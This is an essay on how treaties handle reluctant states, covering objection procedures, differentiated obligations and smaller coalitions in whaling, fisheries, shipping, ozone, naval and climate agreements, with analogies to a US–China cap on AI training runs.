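The International Whaling Commission needs three-fourths of the votes cast for and against to change its catch rules. In 1980 a proposal to ban sperm whale hunting failed because it won only 70 percent, 14 votes to 6. NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* reported that Canada was the only non-whaling country to vote against. If Canada had voted for the ban, the result would have been 15 to 5, exactly the three-fourths required.

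More non-whaling countries then joined the commission. In 1982 it voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, by 25 votes to 7 according to Humane Society International, with five abstentions. The moratorium therefore had 78 percent of the votes cast for or against. If the commission had required unanimity, any one of the seven opponents could have blocked it.

Members had 90 days from the official notification to object. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1985), a later letter to governments, gives the same period. If one government objects, the convention postpones the measure for everyone by another 90 days so that others can object too. A state that would stop whaling only if its competitors did can therefore wait to see whether they object.

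Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling ban, though Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Japan killed 5,519 whales under its objection in the 1985/86 season. It gave up the objection after the United States said it would revoke Japan's access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. But the whaling convention lets governments issue permits for scientific research, and Japan killed another 17,637 whales under these permits before it left the commission in 2019. Norway has hunted commercially under its objection since 1993 and kills more than 500 minke whales a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

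The agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) puts the number of whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986 at more than 44,000, or just over 1,100 a year. The moratorium does not explain most of the fall from the industry's peak of about 70,000 a year, because whalers had already depleted many species and the commission had already cut quotas. A fairer comparison is with Japan's catch in 1985/86, which alone was more than four times the later average for all three countries. The moratorium therefore probably saved many whales, even though the states that most wanted to hunt them found ways to continue.

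### Exemptions that need a partner

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, uses a similar procedure. Two-thirds of the members voting can add a species to Appendix I, which bars commercial trade, or to Appendix II, which requires permits. Members then have 90 days to enter a reservation. A member that enters one counts as a non-member for trade in that species.

This exemption is less useful than an exemption from a whaling ban, because both trading countries must be exempt. Norway, Iceland and Japan all have reservations on several whale species, so they can trade whale meat with each other. The Animal Welfare Institute, another campaign group, reports that Norway exported more than 230 tonnes of whale products under its reservation over 15 years. A Norwegian exporter could not lawfully sell the same meat in Germany, which has no reservation.

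The ivory ban is a larger example. In 1989 the members voted 76 to 11 to move the African elephant to Appendix I. Zimbabwe, Botswana and South Africa entered reservations, which preserved their right to sell ivory, but they lost their main lawful buyer because Japan, then the largest market, did not enter one.

A government that exempted itself from a cap on AI training runs would be closer to Norway's whalers than to Zimbabwe's ivory sellers, because it could exceed the cap without anyone's cooperation unless it depended on foreign suppliers for its chips.

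### Fishing quotas

Objections do the most damage when members share a limited stock, because whatever an exempt fleet takes leaves less for the others. States that accepted the limit then have a reason to object too. The procedure failed this way in the north-east Atlantic, where many agreed limits never took effect.

A 1995 dispute over Greenland halibut, also called turbot, showed how much an objector could gain. That year the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization set a total limit of 27,000 tonnes and gave the European Union 3,400. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes, more than two-thirds of the total. In March, Canada seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters. The settlement in April gave the EU a larger share than the original vote had, but it also required an observer on every vessel.

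The convention that created the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, in force since 2012, makes objecting harder. A member has 60 days to object, and Article 17 allows only two grounds: the measure unjustifiably discriminates against the member, or the measure conflicts with the convention or other relevant international law. The objector must also adopt an alternative measure with equivalent effect, and a review panel examines the objection. In 2013 a panel agreed with Russia that a limit on jack mackerel discriminated against it. In 2018 a panel rejected an objection from Ecuador.

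Under this rule, an objector may disagree about how to restrain its fleet but is still supposed to restrain it. The rule suits fishing fairly well because tonnes of fish are easy to compare. A panel would find it much harder to decide whether a six-month delay in releasing an AI system matched a smaller training run.

### What an objection costs

Critics of objection procedures point out that the exempt state is often the one whose conduct matters most. For example, a whaling ban protects no whales if it binds only countries that don't hunt them. Defenders reply that the procedure makes a reluctant state declare its opposition. The state has to refuse in writing by a fixed date, often with only a few others, whereas under consensus it can ask for more study or let another state block the measure.

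The whaling record gives this reply limited support. Japan withdrew its objection, but mainly because the United States controlled fishing grounds that Japan wanted to use. In Underdal's measure of leverage, Japan's interest in those grounds and America's control over them were both high. Norway objected just as openly and faced much milder consequences. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, the commission said almost nothing about Norwegian whaling after 2001, and other governments took only token diplomatic measures.

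Exposure alone therefore seems to do a state little harm. It makes a refusal easier to punish, but another state must still be willing and able to punish it. If the objector is the most powerful member, it may threaten the other members instead.

### The Net-Zero Framework for shipping

That happened at the IMO in 2025 and 2026. Its Net-Zero Framework would have required ships to use progressively cleaner fuel and charged those that missed their targets, with the money going into a fund partly to help developing countries. The framework was written as an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The treaty's rules, reproduced in South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), offer two routes for amending its annexes.

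| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Two-thirds of the parties voting |
| What happens next | The amendment passes unless one-third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, object | The amendment fails unless two-thirds of the parties, with half of the world's tonnage, accept it |
| Time before it takes effect | At least 16 months | Six months after enough parties accept, whenever that is |
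| Whom it binds | All parties except those that decline it | Only the parties that accept it |

If a treaty has 100 parties with fleets of equal size, 34 of them can stop an amendment under either tacit or explicit acceptance. They have to object to stop it under tacit acceptance, whereas doing nothing is enough under explicit acceptance.

In April 2025 the members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* lists the EU, China, India, Japan and South Korea among the supporters. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping association BIMCO, is less positive about the result, pointing out that many states abstained and the United States did not attend. Formal adoption was due in October and required two-thirds of the votes.

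Before the October meeting, Washington threatened countries that supported the framework with tariffs, port levies and visa restrictions. During the meeting it also proposed switching to explicit acceptance, as Wittels (2025) reported in *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*. According to BIMCO, this mattered because the draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance, and under explicit acceptance the draft might have taken effect much later or never.

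Saudi Arabia called for a one-year adjournment, which passed by 57 votes to 49 with 21 abstentions, so the members did not vote on the procedure or the framework. China and India voted to postpone, and Japan and South Korea abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. All four had voted for the draft in April.

India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed* reports that researchers at University College London saw these changes as evidence that the American threats had worked. They are probably right, though some governments may also have had doubts about the framework itself. The delay may have saved the framework from defeat, since The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) describes a strong possibility that it would have lost a vote.

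The United States continued to oppose tacit acceptance in 2026, calling it "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" in a submission quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net Zero Framework after formal submission*. But most of the states that spoke at a working group in November backed the original design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). The IMO had reserved December 4 to resume the adjourned session and vote. On November 30 it gave that day to the regular committee instead, so no vote could take place, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

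The committee approved the outline of a weaker package. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes:

- The framework had two levels of fuel targets, with charges that depended on which level a ship missed. The outline begins with a single level that later splits into two, and it leaves the targets and the date of the split undecided.
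- Shipping companies could invest in projects to decarbonize shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund.
- The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest instead of 2027.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, implementation and verification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). That concern helps to explain why governments use majority votes less often than their treaties allow. American pressure had also continued. According to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), a US official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the effort.

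The United States would have gained little by letting the majority adopt the amendment and then declining it. MARPOL requires its parties to treat the ships of non-parties no more favorably than their own, so American ships would probably have faced the rules in foreign ports anyway. American importers would also have paid more for freight on foreign ships. A weak exemption limits the harm an objector can do, as with ivory, but it also gives a powerful state more reason to block the measure.

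The case supports Underdal's broader view that a formal majority rule does not remove a powerful state's influence. It is weaker evidence that one laggard can dictate the result, because the United States had many allies, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Liberia, which has one of the largest merchant fleets. Since the vote never took place, nobody knows whether the framework still had two-thirds support. The opponents have not won outright either, because the outline leaves open a mandatory charge, whereas Washington had proposed a voluntary reward scheme. Negotiations on the new text resume in April 2027.

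### If there are only two parties

In a treaty between two governments, a majority requires both votes, so each government already has a veto and a right to object adds nothing to it. If China exempted itself from a joint cap on training runs, only the United States would remain bound, and it would have little reason to keep to the cap.

Counting silence as consent could still be useful. Suppose the two governments agreed on a cap and asked a joint technical body to propose a lower one each year, to keep pace with better training methods. The new cap would take effect after 90 days unless either government objected, in which case the old cap would continue. The procedure could not commit the less ambitious government to more than it was willing to accept, but that government would have to refuse openly and by a deadline. This would help most if the obstacle was slow administration or a reluctance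 to reopen talks, as it probably was with the early amendments on safety at sea.

The procedure might also reduce the number of domestic vetoes. Under the U.S. Code's *MARPOL Protocol; proposed amendments*, the Secretary of State can act on amendments to several MARPOL annexes and can declare that the United States does not accept an amendment. A similar arrangement for an AI treaty could let the Senate approve the treaty once instead of voting on every new cap. Senators who foresaw this might demand tighter limits on what the technical body could propose.

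An objection should release both governments from the new cap, since neither would want to be the only one restrained. The whaling convention serves a similar purpose by giving states an extra 90 days to respond to each other's objections. The two governments could also borrow the South Pacific rule, which requires an objector to give reasons and offer an equivalent measure. They would then need a panel that both trusted and that had access to information about their AI programs that neither may want to share.

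A treaty modeled more closely on the Montreal Protocol would let an outside panel lower the cap, within a range the treaty sets, without either government's approval. The less ambitious government would have to consent only once, to the range. It would probably insist on a narrow range, and it could still withdraw if the treaty allowed that.

Public exposure would also work differently in a treaty with only two parties. When Japan objected to the moratorium, the United States could punish it by closing fishing grounds. If Washington or Beijing objected to a new AI cap, the only other party that could respond would be its main rival, which might already have used much of its leverage in other disputes. Adding countries would bring more potential critics and let a majority adopt stricter rules. But if the United States or China objected, its companies could keep building some of the world's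 most capable systems.

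## Treaties that set different obligations for different parties

Neither government in a two-party treaty can outvote the other, but they can accept different obligations. The less ambitious one can take on a duty it can bear while the other does more.

If the neighbors sharing the cost of a fence must pay equal amounts, they can spend at most $600. If one can pay $1,000 and the other $300, they can spend $1,300. More generally, if *a*ᵢ is the most that party *i* would accept, a uniform rule limits the total from *n* parties to *n* × min(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), while differentiated obligations allow up to *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ. The least willing party still has to consent to the agreement, but its reluctance limits only its own share.

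This assumes that the keener neighbor will pay $1,000 while the other pays $300. The keener neighbor might refuse, either because it finds the split unfair or because paying more would put it at a disadvantage. In the race version of the AI example, A had no reason to delay longer than B unless B offered something in return. Rivals need unequal duties that leave a balance both can tolerate.

### What a treaty can vary

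A treaty can set different targets, such as an 80 percent cut in emissions for one country and a 30 percent cut for another. It can set the same cut for both but give one of them ten more years. It can also impose different kinds of duty, requiring one country to stay under a limit and another only to report its emissions. Or it can provide some members with money or technology. Rajamani (2013), in *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime*, finds all of these in the climate treaties, along with smaller concessions such as a later base year or milder treatment for missing a target.

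Extra time to comply is the easiest concession to end because it runs out on a fixed date. A difference in the level or kind of obligation usually lasts until the parties agree to change it, and the country with the lighter obligation may be able to veto the change.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries both extra time and help. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. After the members tightened the treaty, developed countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from small exemptions. If all countries had shared one deadline, and developing countries had accepted nothing earlier than 2010, the largest users could have continued for another 14 years.

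The delay did not satisfy China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators and at first stayed out of the protocol. They could not stop it from taking effect. It needed 11 ratifications from states with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, so only the largest consumers could block it, and according to the United Nations University, two or three of them would have been enough. But China and India were pivotal to whether the treaty would work, because their future growth could have canceled much of what the others achieved.

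In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries incurred by complying. They set its budget for the first three years at $160 million and promised another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members, so the money was probably not their only reason for joining.

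Donors could not run the fund alone. *UNCED and the Development of International Environmental Law* (Sand, 1993) describes an executive committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from the other parties, and a chair that alternated between the two groups each year. The amended protocol also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the promised money and technology. The commitments are reciprocal but not strictly matched, since one side pays and the other phases out its chemicals.

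The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, refrigerants that do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. It divided countries into four groups.

| Group | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| China and most other developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
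| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

The United States and China have both ratified the amendment, which gives them different schedules. If every country had followed the schedule of India's group, none would have faced a limit before 2028.

Developing countries also received a later baseline, a concession that the percentages don't show. Developed countries measure their cuts from a baseline that uses their HFC consumption in 2011–13, while China's group uses 2020–22 and India's uses 2024–26. The later groups could keep increasing their consumption in the meantime, and they had some reason to, because higher consumption in the base years means higher limits afterward. Any treaty that bases its limits on future levels of activity creates this incentive.

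### Sulphur limits based on ecological damage

Britain and Ireland were among the countries that stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol, which required every party to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent. Negotiators of its 1994 successor, the Oslo Protocol, started instead from the damage sulphur caused. Scientists estimated each area's "critical load", the amount of sulphur its soils and lakes could absorb over the long term without harm. A computer model then calculated which countries could reduce the excess most cheaply, given their costs and where the wind carried their emissions.

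The negotiators aimed to close about 60 percent of the gap between existing deposits and critical loads. For example, if a forest received 10 units of sulphur a year and could absorb only 5 (its critical load), closing 60 percent of the gap would bring deposits down to 7. A ton emitted upwind of Scandinavia's sensitive lakes therefore mattered more than a ton emitted in Portugal.

The resulting limits varied widely. Compared with 1980, Germany had to cut its emissions by 83 percent by 2000, Sweden by 80 percent, France by 74 percent, Spain by 35 percent and Ireland by 30 percent. Portugal did not have to cut its emissions at all by then. Britain, whose emissions caused much of the damage in Scandinavia, promised cuts of 50 percent by 2000 and 80 percent by 2010. Britain and Ireland both ratified the protocol.

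Britain's extra decade was partly a political concession, since the model did not require it. The ecological method still gave governments a reason for unequal cuts other than bargaining power, and it brought in a major polluter that had refused a flat 30 percent cut. Researchers disagree about how much the treaty achieved, and Finus and Tjøtta judged it shallow. Setting different obligations can allow keen states to do more, but it can also result in a treaty that only lists what each government already planned to do.

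### The Washington Naval Treaty

Environmental treaties usually give the weaker party a lighter duty. In an arms treaty, the weaker party may have to accept a lower ceiling, which is harder to present as a favor. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is the closest historical case to capping rivals of unequal strength. It set these limits on total tonnage:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers | Battleship limit as a share of the largest |
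|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

A uniform limit would probably have failed. A limit of 315,000 tons would have required the United States and Britain to give up their lead over Japan, and a limit of 525,000 tons would have allowed Japan to build up to equality with them.

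The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some still under construction, if the other powers made cuts too. He proposed to base each navy's share of tonnage on its existing strength. Japan's naval planners wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, which they thought would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, but Hughes insisted on 60 percent.

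American codebreakers were reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegates and learned that Japan would settle for 60 percent if it had to. Without this unusual advantage, the United States might well have conceded a higher share.

Japan also had good reasons to accept the ratio. Its navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country, so without a treaty its share might have dropped below 60 percent. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. A 60 percent fleet was worth more to Japan without strong rival bases nearby, and Underdal's law leaves out trades of this kind.

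The limits held as long as the treaty lasted. From 1923 to the end of 1936, the three largest navies began no new battleships. Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a country could build. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded that size, and the treaty did not provide for inspections.

At the London conference of 1930, Japan accepted limits on smaller warships too. It won equality in submarines and a limit of about 70 percent of American tonnage for cruisers, destroyers and submarines together, but its limit for heavy cruisers was only about 60 percent. Many naval officers and nationalists saw the result as a humiliation. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of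 1936. It then demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, and walked out of the next conference when they refused.

Resentment of the ratio was only one cause of the collapse. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its leaders increasingly wanted a fleet for expansion. An equal limit might have pleased the navy without restraining it much. Still, the treaty lasted only while Japan's government thought a lower rank was better than an unrestricted naval race.

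### Kyoto and Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change set different emissions limits for different developed countries. For 2008–12, it required the European Union to cut its emissions by 8 percent from 1990 levels, the United States by 7 percent and Japan by 6 percent. Russia only had to avoid an increase, and Australia could emit 8 percent more. The difference between developed and developing countries was sharper, because developing countries had no limits and no date on which limits would begin.

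Rajamani describes this degree of leadership by developed countries as "yet to be seen elsewhere in international law," and sees it as part of the reason the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. In a letter to four senators, President George W. Bush objected that the protocol exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India. Victor thinks the approach could not have worked for long because most of the growth in emissions came from the exempt countries. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, before Kyoto's first target period began.

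The Montreal Protocol had given developing countries a later deadline, but the Kyoto Protocol set no deadline for them. It also gave them no duty that would tighten automatically as they grew richer, so governments had to reopen the treaty's division between developed and developing countries to add one.

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge and renews it every five years. According to *Shifting Traction* (Huggins and Karim, 2016), the agreement, unlike the Kyoto Protocol, does not set different substantive duties to cut emissions for developed and developing countries. The text still says that developed countries should take the lead. But during the talks that led to the agreement, Rajamani had already noticed a move from special treatment for developing countries toward flexibility for all countries.

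The Paris Agreement replaced a common minimum with a separate pledge from each party, so the European Union can promise a large cut even if India is cautious. But the agreement doesn't make India's pledge depend on Europe's, so neither can secure more from the other by offering more. Each state acts alone in the same way in the first worked example on AI delays. As in that example, Paris-style pledges do better than matching commitments when the less ambitious party is far behind the other, and much worse when it is close.

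Victor is more hopeful. Governments that are unsure what they can deliver tend to promise little if the promise is binding, but may set more ambitious goals if it is not. Victor cites research on acid rain in Europe and pollution in the North Sea, where regular reviews helped turn such goals into practical plans. In Victor's account, trade agreements also began with modest commitments that suited each member, and deepened as confidence grew.

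A weakness of Paris, which Victor also points out, is that its members share a goal for limiting global warming but no country is responsible for any particular part of the effort. In December 2024 the United States pledged to cut its emissions by 61 to 66 percent from 2005 levels by 2035. In September 2025 China promised a cut of 7 to 10 percent from its peak by the same year. The two pledges use different base years, and neither depends on the other. China's pledge stayed in place when the United States left the agreement in January 2026, whereas strict matching would have released China from its pledge.

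### Getting past the slowest boat

A laggard can also hold up a treaty by taking years to ratify it. In the early 1990s Peter Sand, a lawyer who worked on the 1992 Rio environmental summit, collected ways around what Sand called the "slowest boat" rule. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) summarizes three of these "fast tracks."

Governments can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The GATT operated this way for more than forty years. When European states adopted a protocol in 1984 to finance air pollution monitoring, they agreed to pay voluntarily until it entered into force. They contributed $3.4 million, enough to run the program until that happened in 1988.

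States can also issue a joint declaration instead of a treaty, using "should" rather than "shall." Such "soft law" needs no ratification and can apply at once. They can also ratify one treaty that lets an international body update technical standards, as they have done for telecommunications, the post and public health. Sand recognized that this weakens democratic control, since national parliaments do not vote on each new standard. One remedy is to let a government opt out, as the fishing and whaling treaties do through their objection procedures.

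These methods mainly save time. They help when a government supports a measure but its legislature is slow, and they do little when the government itself opposes it. The rest of Sand's catalogue deals with the level of commitment, and includes incentives for reluctant states, different obligations for different states, regional agreements, and encouraging some states to do more than the treaty requires.

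SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, is an example of provisional restraint between rivals. The United States never ratified it, but for several years both governments said they would broadly observe its limits. Neither starting this arrangement nor ending it, as President Reagan did in 1986, required a Senate vote.

### Whether unequal duties are fair

Critics of differentiation say it becomes hard to undo. Castro (2014) accepts that special treatment may be necessary to bring some countries into an agreement, but warns that some types create incentives that make broader and deeper cooperation harder later. A country whose category gives it light obligations has a reason to stay in that category.

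Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, Australia, Japan and others proposed new ways to sort countries, such as by income per person. Australia argued that more advanced economies were now outside the list of developed countries than on it. The G-77, the main bloc of developing countries, announced its "firm rejection" of any attempt to divide its members. Rajamani explains that many members saw this as a threat to the unity that gave them bargaining power.

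Categories can even affect where diplomats sit. Sand recalls that when talks on the Rio Declaration stalled, negotiators looked for a round table, hoping it would encourage consensus. The developing countries insisted on occupying exactly half of it. Russia and other former Eastern bloc countries reluctantly sat with the other half because there was no third group to join.

Resentment can also come from parties with heavier obligations. The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, but voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country. The senators who supported the treaty accepted China's later schedule but objected to the developing-country status that justified it.

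In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based long-range nuclear missiles at about 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers. The United States had more bombers and warheads, which the freeze did not cover, so the agreement was less one-sided than the launcher limits alone would make it. Congress still asked that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States, and in 1974 the two countries' leaders agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers combined.

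*Differential Treatment in Environmental Law* (Cullet, 2016) defends unequal duties. Cullet acknowledges the complaints that they should be temporary, often benefit the wrong countries and weaken environmental protection, but argues that they remain crucial while countries are so unequal. He would choose the beneficiaries by environmental and social indicators, which would answer part of the objection to fixed categories. The G-77 relied on history as well as need, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the problem and that their responsibility would not disappear as others grew.

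The case for equal duties also depends on what the parties make equal. Suppose one navy has 500,000 tons of ships and its rival has 300,000.

| Equal rule | Larger navy | Smaller navy | Smaller as a share of larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ceiling of 300,000 tons | 300,000 | 300,000 | 100% |
| Same 20% cut | 400,000 | 240,000 | 60% |
| Same cut of 100,000 tons | 400,000 | 200,000 | 50% |

All three rules treat the navies equally in some respect, but depending on the rule, the smaller navy could end up anywhere from half its rival's size to the same size. Countries that agree on equal treatment can therefore still argue over rank. Equality can still be useful, because governments can defend an equal number at home more easily than a ratio, as the American response to the 1972 missile freeze suggests.

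The record of environmental treaties favors giving some countries more time and funding over exempting them permanently. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had their own deadlines, which eventually took effect. The comparison with the Kyoto Protocol is not entirely fair, since replacing CFCs was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. But it suggests that a weaker obligation causes less trouble later if the treaty already specifies when it will tighten.

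### What an unequal cap requires

Rivals who want unequal caps first need something they can count. Battleships met that need better than AI capability does, because they were large, took years to build and had a tonnage that navies could estimate. Even so, navies could compete in ships the treaty did not cap, as they did with cruisers.

The parties also have to agree on shares. Existing strength is an obvious starting point, and it allowed Hughes to present the ratio as a freeze instead of a demand that Japan fall behind. But it favors whoever is ahead on the chosen date. If the parties announce that date in advance, each has a reason to build as much as it can before then. A past date avoids this problem, but a country that has grown quickly since then will probably object.

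Finally, the weaker party has to accept a lower position. Katō did so because Japan expected to do worse in an arms race and because it received a concession on bases. A state that expects to catch up has much less reason to agree, since a fixed ratio would keep it below the position it could reach alone. It may accept a short agreement or a ratio that changes over time, as the Kigali schedules do, but the stronger party would then have to agree in advance to lose some of its lead.

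## Agreements that went ahead without the laggard or changed its interests

An unequal cap still needs the laggard's consent. Governments that cannot get it may go ahead in a smaller group, or they may try to penalize refusal or reward agreement. They can also stop insisting on a binding promise, hoping the laggard will then offer more.

### Fewer countries at the table

Victor (2006) argued in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* that overcoming Underdal's law requires limiting key climate agreements to the most important countries and giving them strong incentives not to defect. In 2016, Victor wrote that when the UN climate talks tried to include everyone, the 1992 framework convention required little of its members and the 2009 Copenhagen conference ended in gridlock. Victor concluded that large agreements are harder to reach and "gravitate toward the least ambitious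 actor who is allowed in the room."

The most important countries may not be the keenest to act. Victor acknowledges that the countries most eager to control emissions produce a small and shrinking share of them. A group of only keen countries may therefore account for too little of the problem, and adding the most important countries may bring in the laggard.

Victor's example of a serious small group is the joint climate announcement by the United States and China in November 2014. The United States promised to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, and China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two governments did not have to wait for almost 200 others, but neither pledge depended on the other.

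### Climate clubs

A climate club starts with countries keen to cut emissions and then gives reluctant ones a reason to join. Outsiders also benefit from the club's cuts, so the club needs to offer members something it can withhold from outsiders, such as lower tariffs. *Climate change mitigation* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2016), a review that Underdal co-wrote, calls such a benefit a "club good." The club can also promise deeper cuts if others join, or pay them to join.

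Hovi and colleagues tested these incentives in a computer model. Each member spends 1 percent of its GDP on cutting emissions, and if every country joined, the avoided damage would be worth 3 percent of world output, three times what the world spent. But a country with a tenth of world output would get back only 0.3 percent of its GDP from its own cuts, assuming that cuts and benefits are both proportional to the size of each economy.

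| What the club offers | Typical result in the model |
|---|---|
| Deeper cuts if others join | Little growth, although the United States and the EU together can bring in China |
| A club good worth about as much as a US–EU trade deal | Members produce one-third to two-thirds of world emissions |
| Both of these | In many cases, members produce about 80 percent of world emissions |
| Payments from the United States or the EU alone | Members produce more than half of world emissions, at a cost of $60–70 billion a year |

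The approach in the first row is the closest to a reciprocal commitment on AI. It usually failed in the main version of the model because outsiders get most of the benefit of deeper cuts anyway. It worked better when Hovi and colleagues assumed that cutting emissions would prevent more damage. Large emitters were the most likely to respond, which is mildly encouraging for a pledge between two large powers.

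These results depend on founders willing to take on the burden before anyone follows them, and on differences between countries. Clubs did far worse in a version of the model where all countries were alike. Hovi and colleagues cite a study of 17 existing climate clubs that found they were little more than forums for political dialogue. Most offered no substantial club good, so they did not really test the idea.

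### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including enough developed countries to cover 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced about 36 percent of those emissions and Russia about 17 percent. Victor notes that the two together could block the treaty, but neither could alone.

Going ahead without one laggard can increase the concessions needed to keep others. When the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the remaining countries had 64 percent of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, still enough for it to take effect. Without Russia they would have had only 47 percent, so the American departure gave Russia a veto. Russia used this leverage and ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The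 protocol took effect in February 2005. Japan and Canada had also gained leverage, and in 2001 the other parties let them count more of the carbon their forests absorbed.

According to Hovi and colleagues, the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for 37 countries that produced about 20 percent of world emissions, and the required cuts were only about 5 percent from 1990 levels. Canada later withdrew, and fewer countries accepted targets for the second commitment period. Hovi and colleagues think the UN climate agreements probably reduced emissions somewhat, but world emissions were still at a record high by 2015. The protocol could enter into force without the United States, but solving the climate problem came much closer to requiring the participation of both the United States and China, which had no target.

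### The landmine ban

In 1996 a UN conference that worked by consensus restricted the use of anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside that conference. At the final talks in Oslo in 1997, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the ban went ahead without the United States, Russia or China.

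The Mine Ban Treaty achieved a great deal among its members. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 94 of them have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams around the world cleared 163 square kilometers of land and destroyed 115,000 mines in 2025.

The ban may also have changed how some countries outside it behaved. *Norms without the great powers* argues that it created a social standard that influenced even the United States. American conduct fits this argument fairly well. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. However, the United States had already stopped exporting them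 in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty was not the only cause. In December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use the mines anywhere in the world.

Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland joined anyway between 2003 and 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026), but all five have now left, citing the threat that became clear when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine has announced that it is suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. The ban still binds 162 countries, but mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, more than a quarter of them in Myanmar, which never joined (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

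Most members benefited from the agreement even without the absent powers. A country that clears mines from its own fields protects its farmers, whatever Russia does. But Finland and the Baltic states wanted mines as a defense against Russia, so their restraint depended on how dangerous Russia seemed. A government that restrained its AI developers while its main rival did not would be in much the same position as Finland.

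### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a harder test, because the absent states own all the weapons. In 2017, 122 governments voted for it at a UN conference that the nuclear-armed states boycotted. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) counts 75 parties and 26 further signatories, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the total is likely to grow.

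The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes the United States, Russia and China, and its review conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2026 the conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

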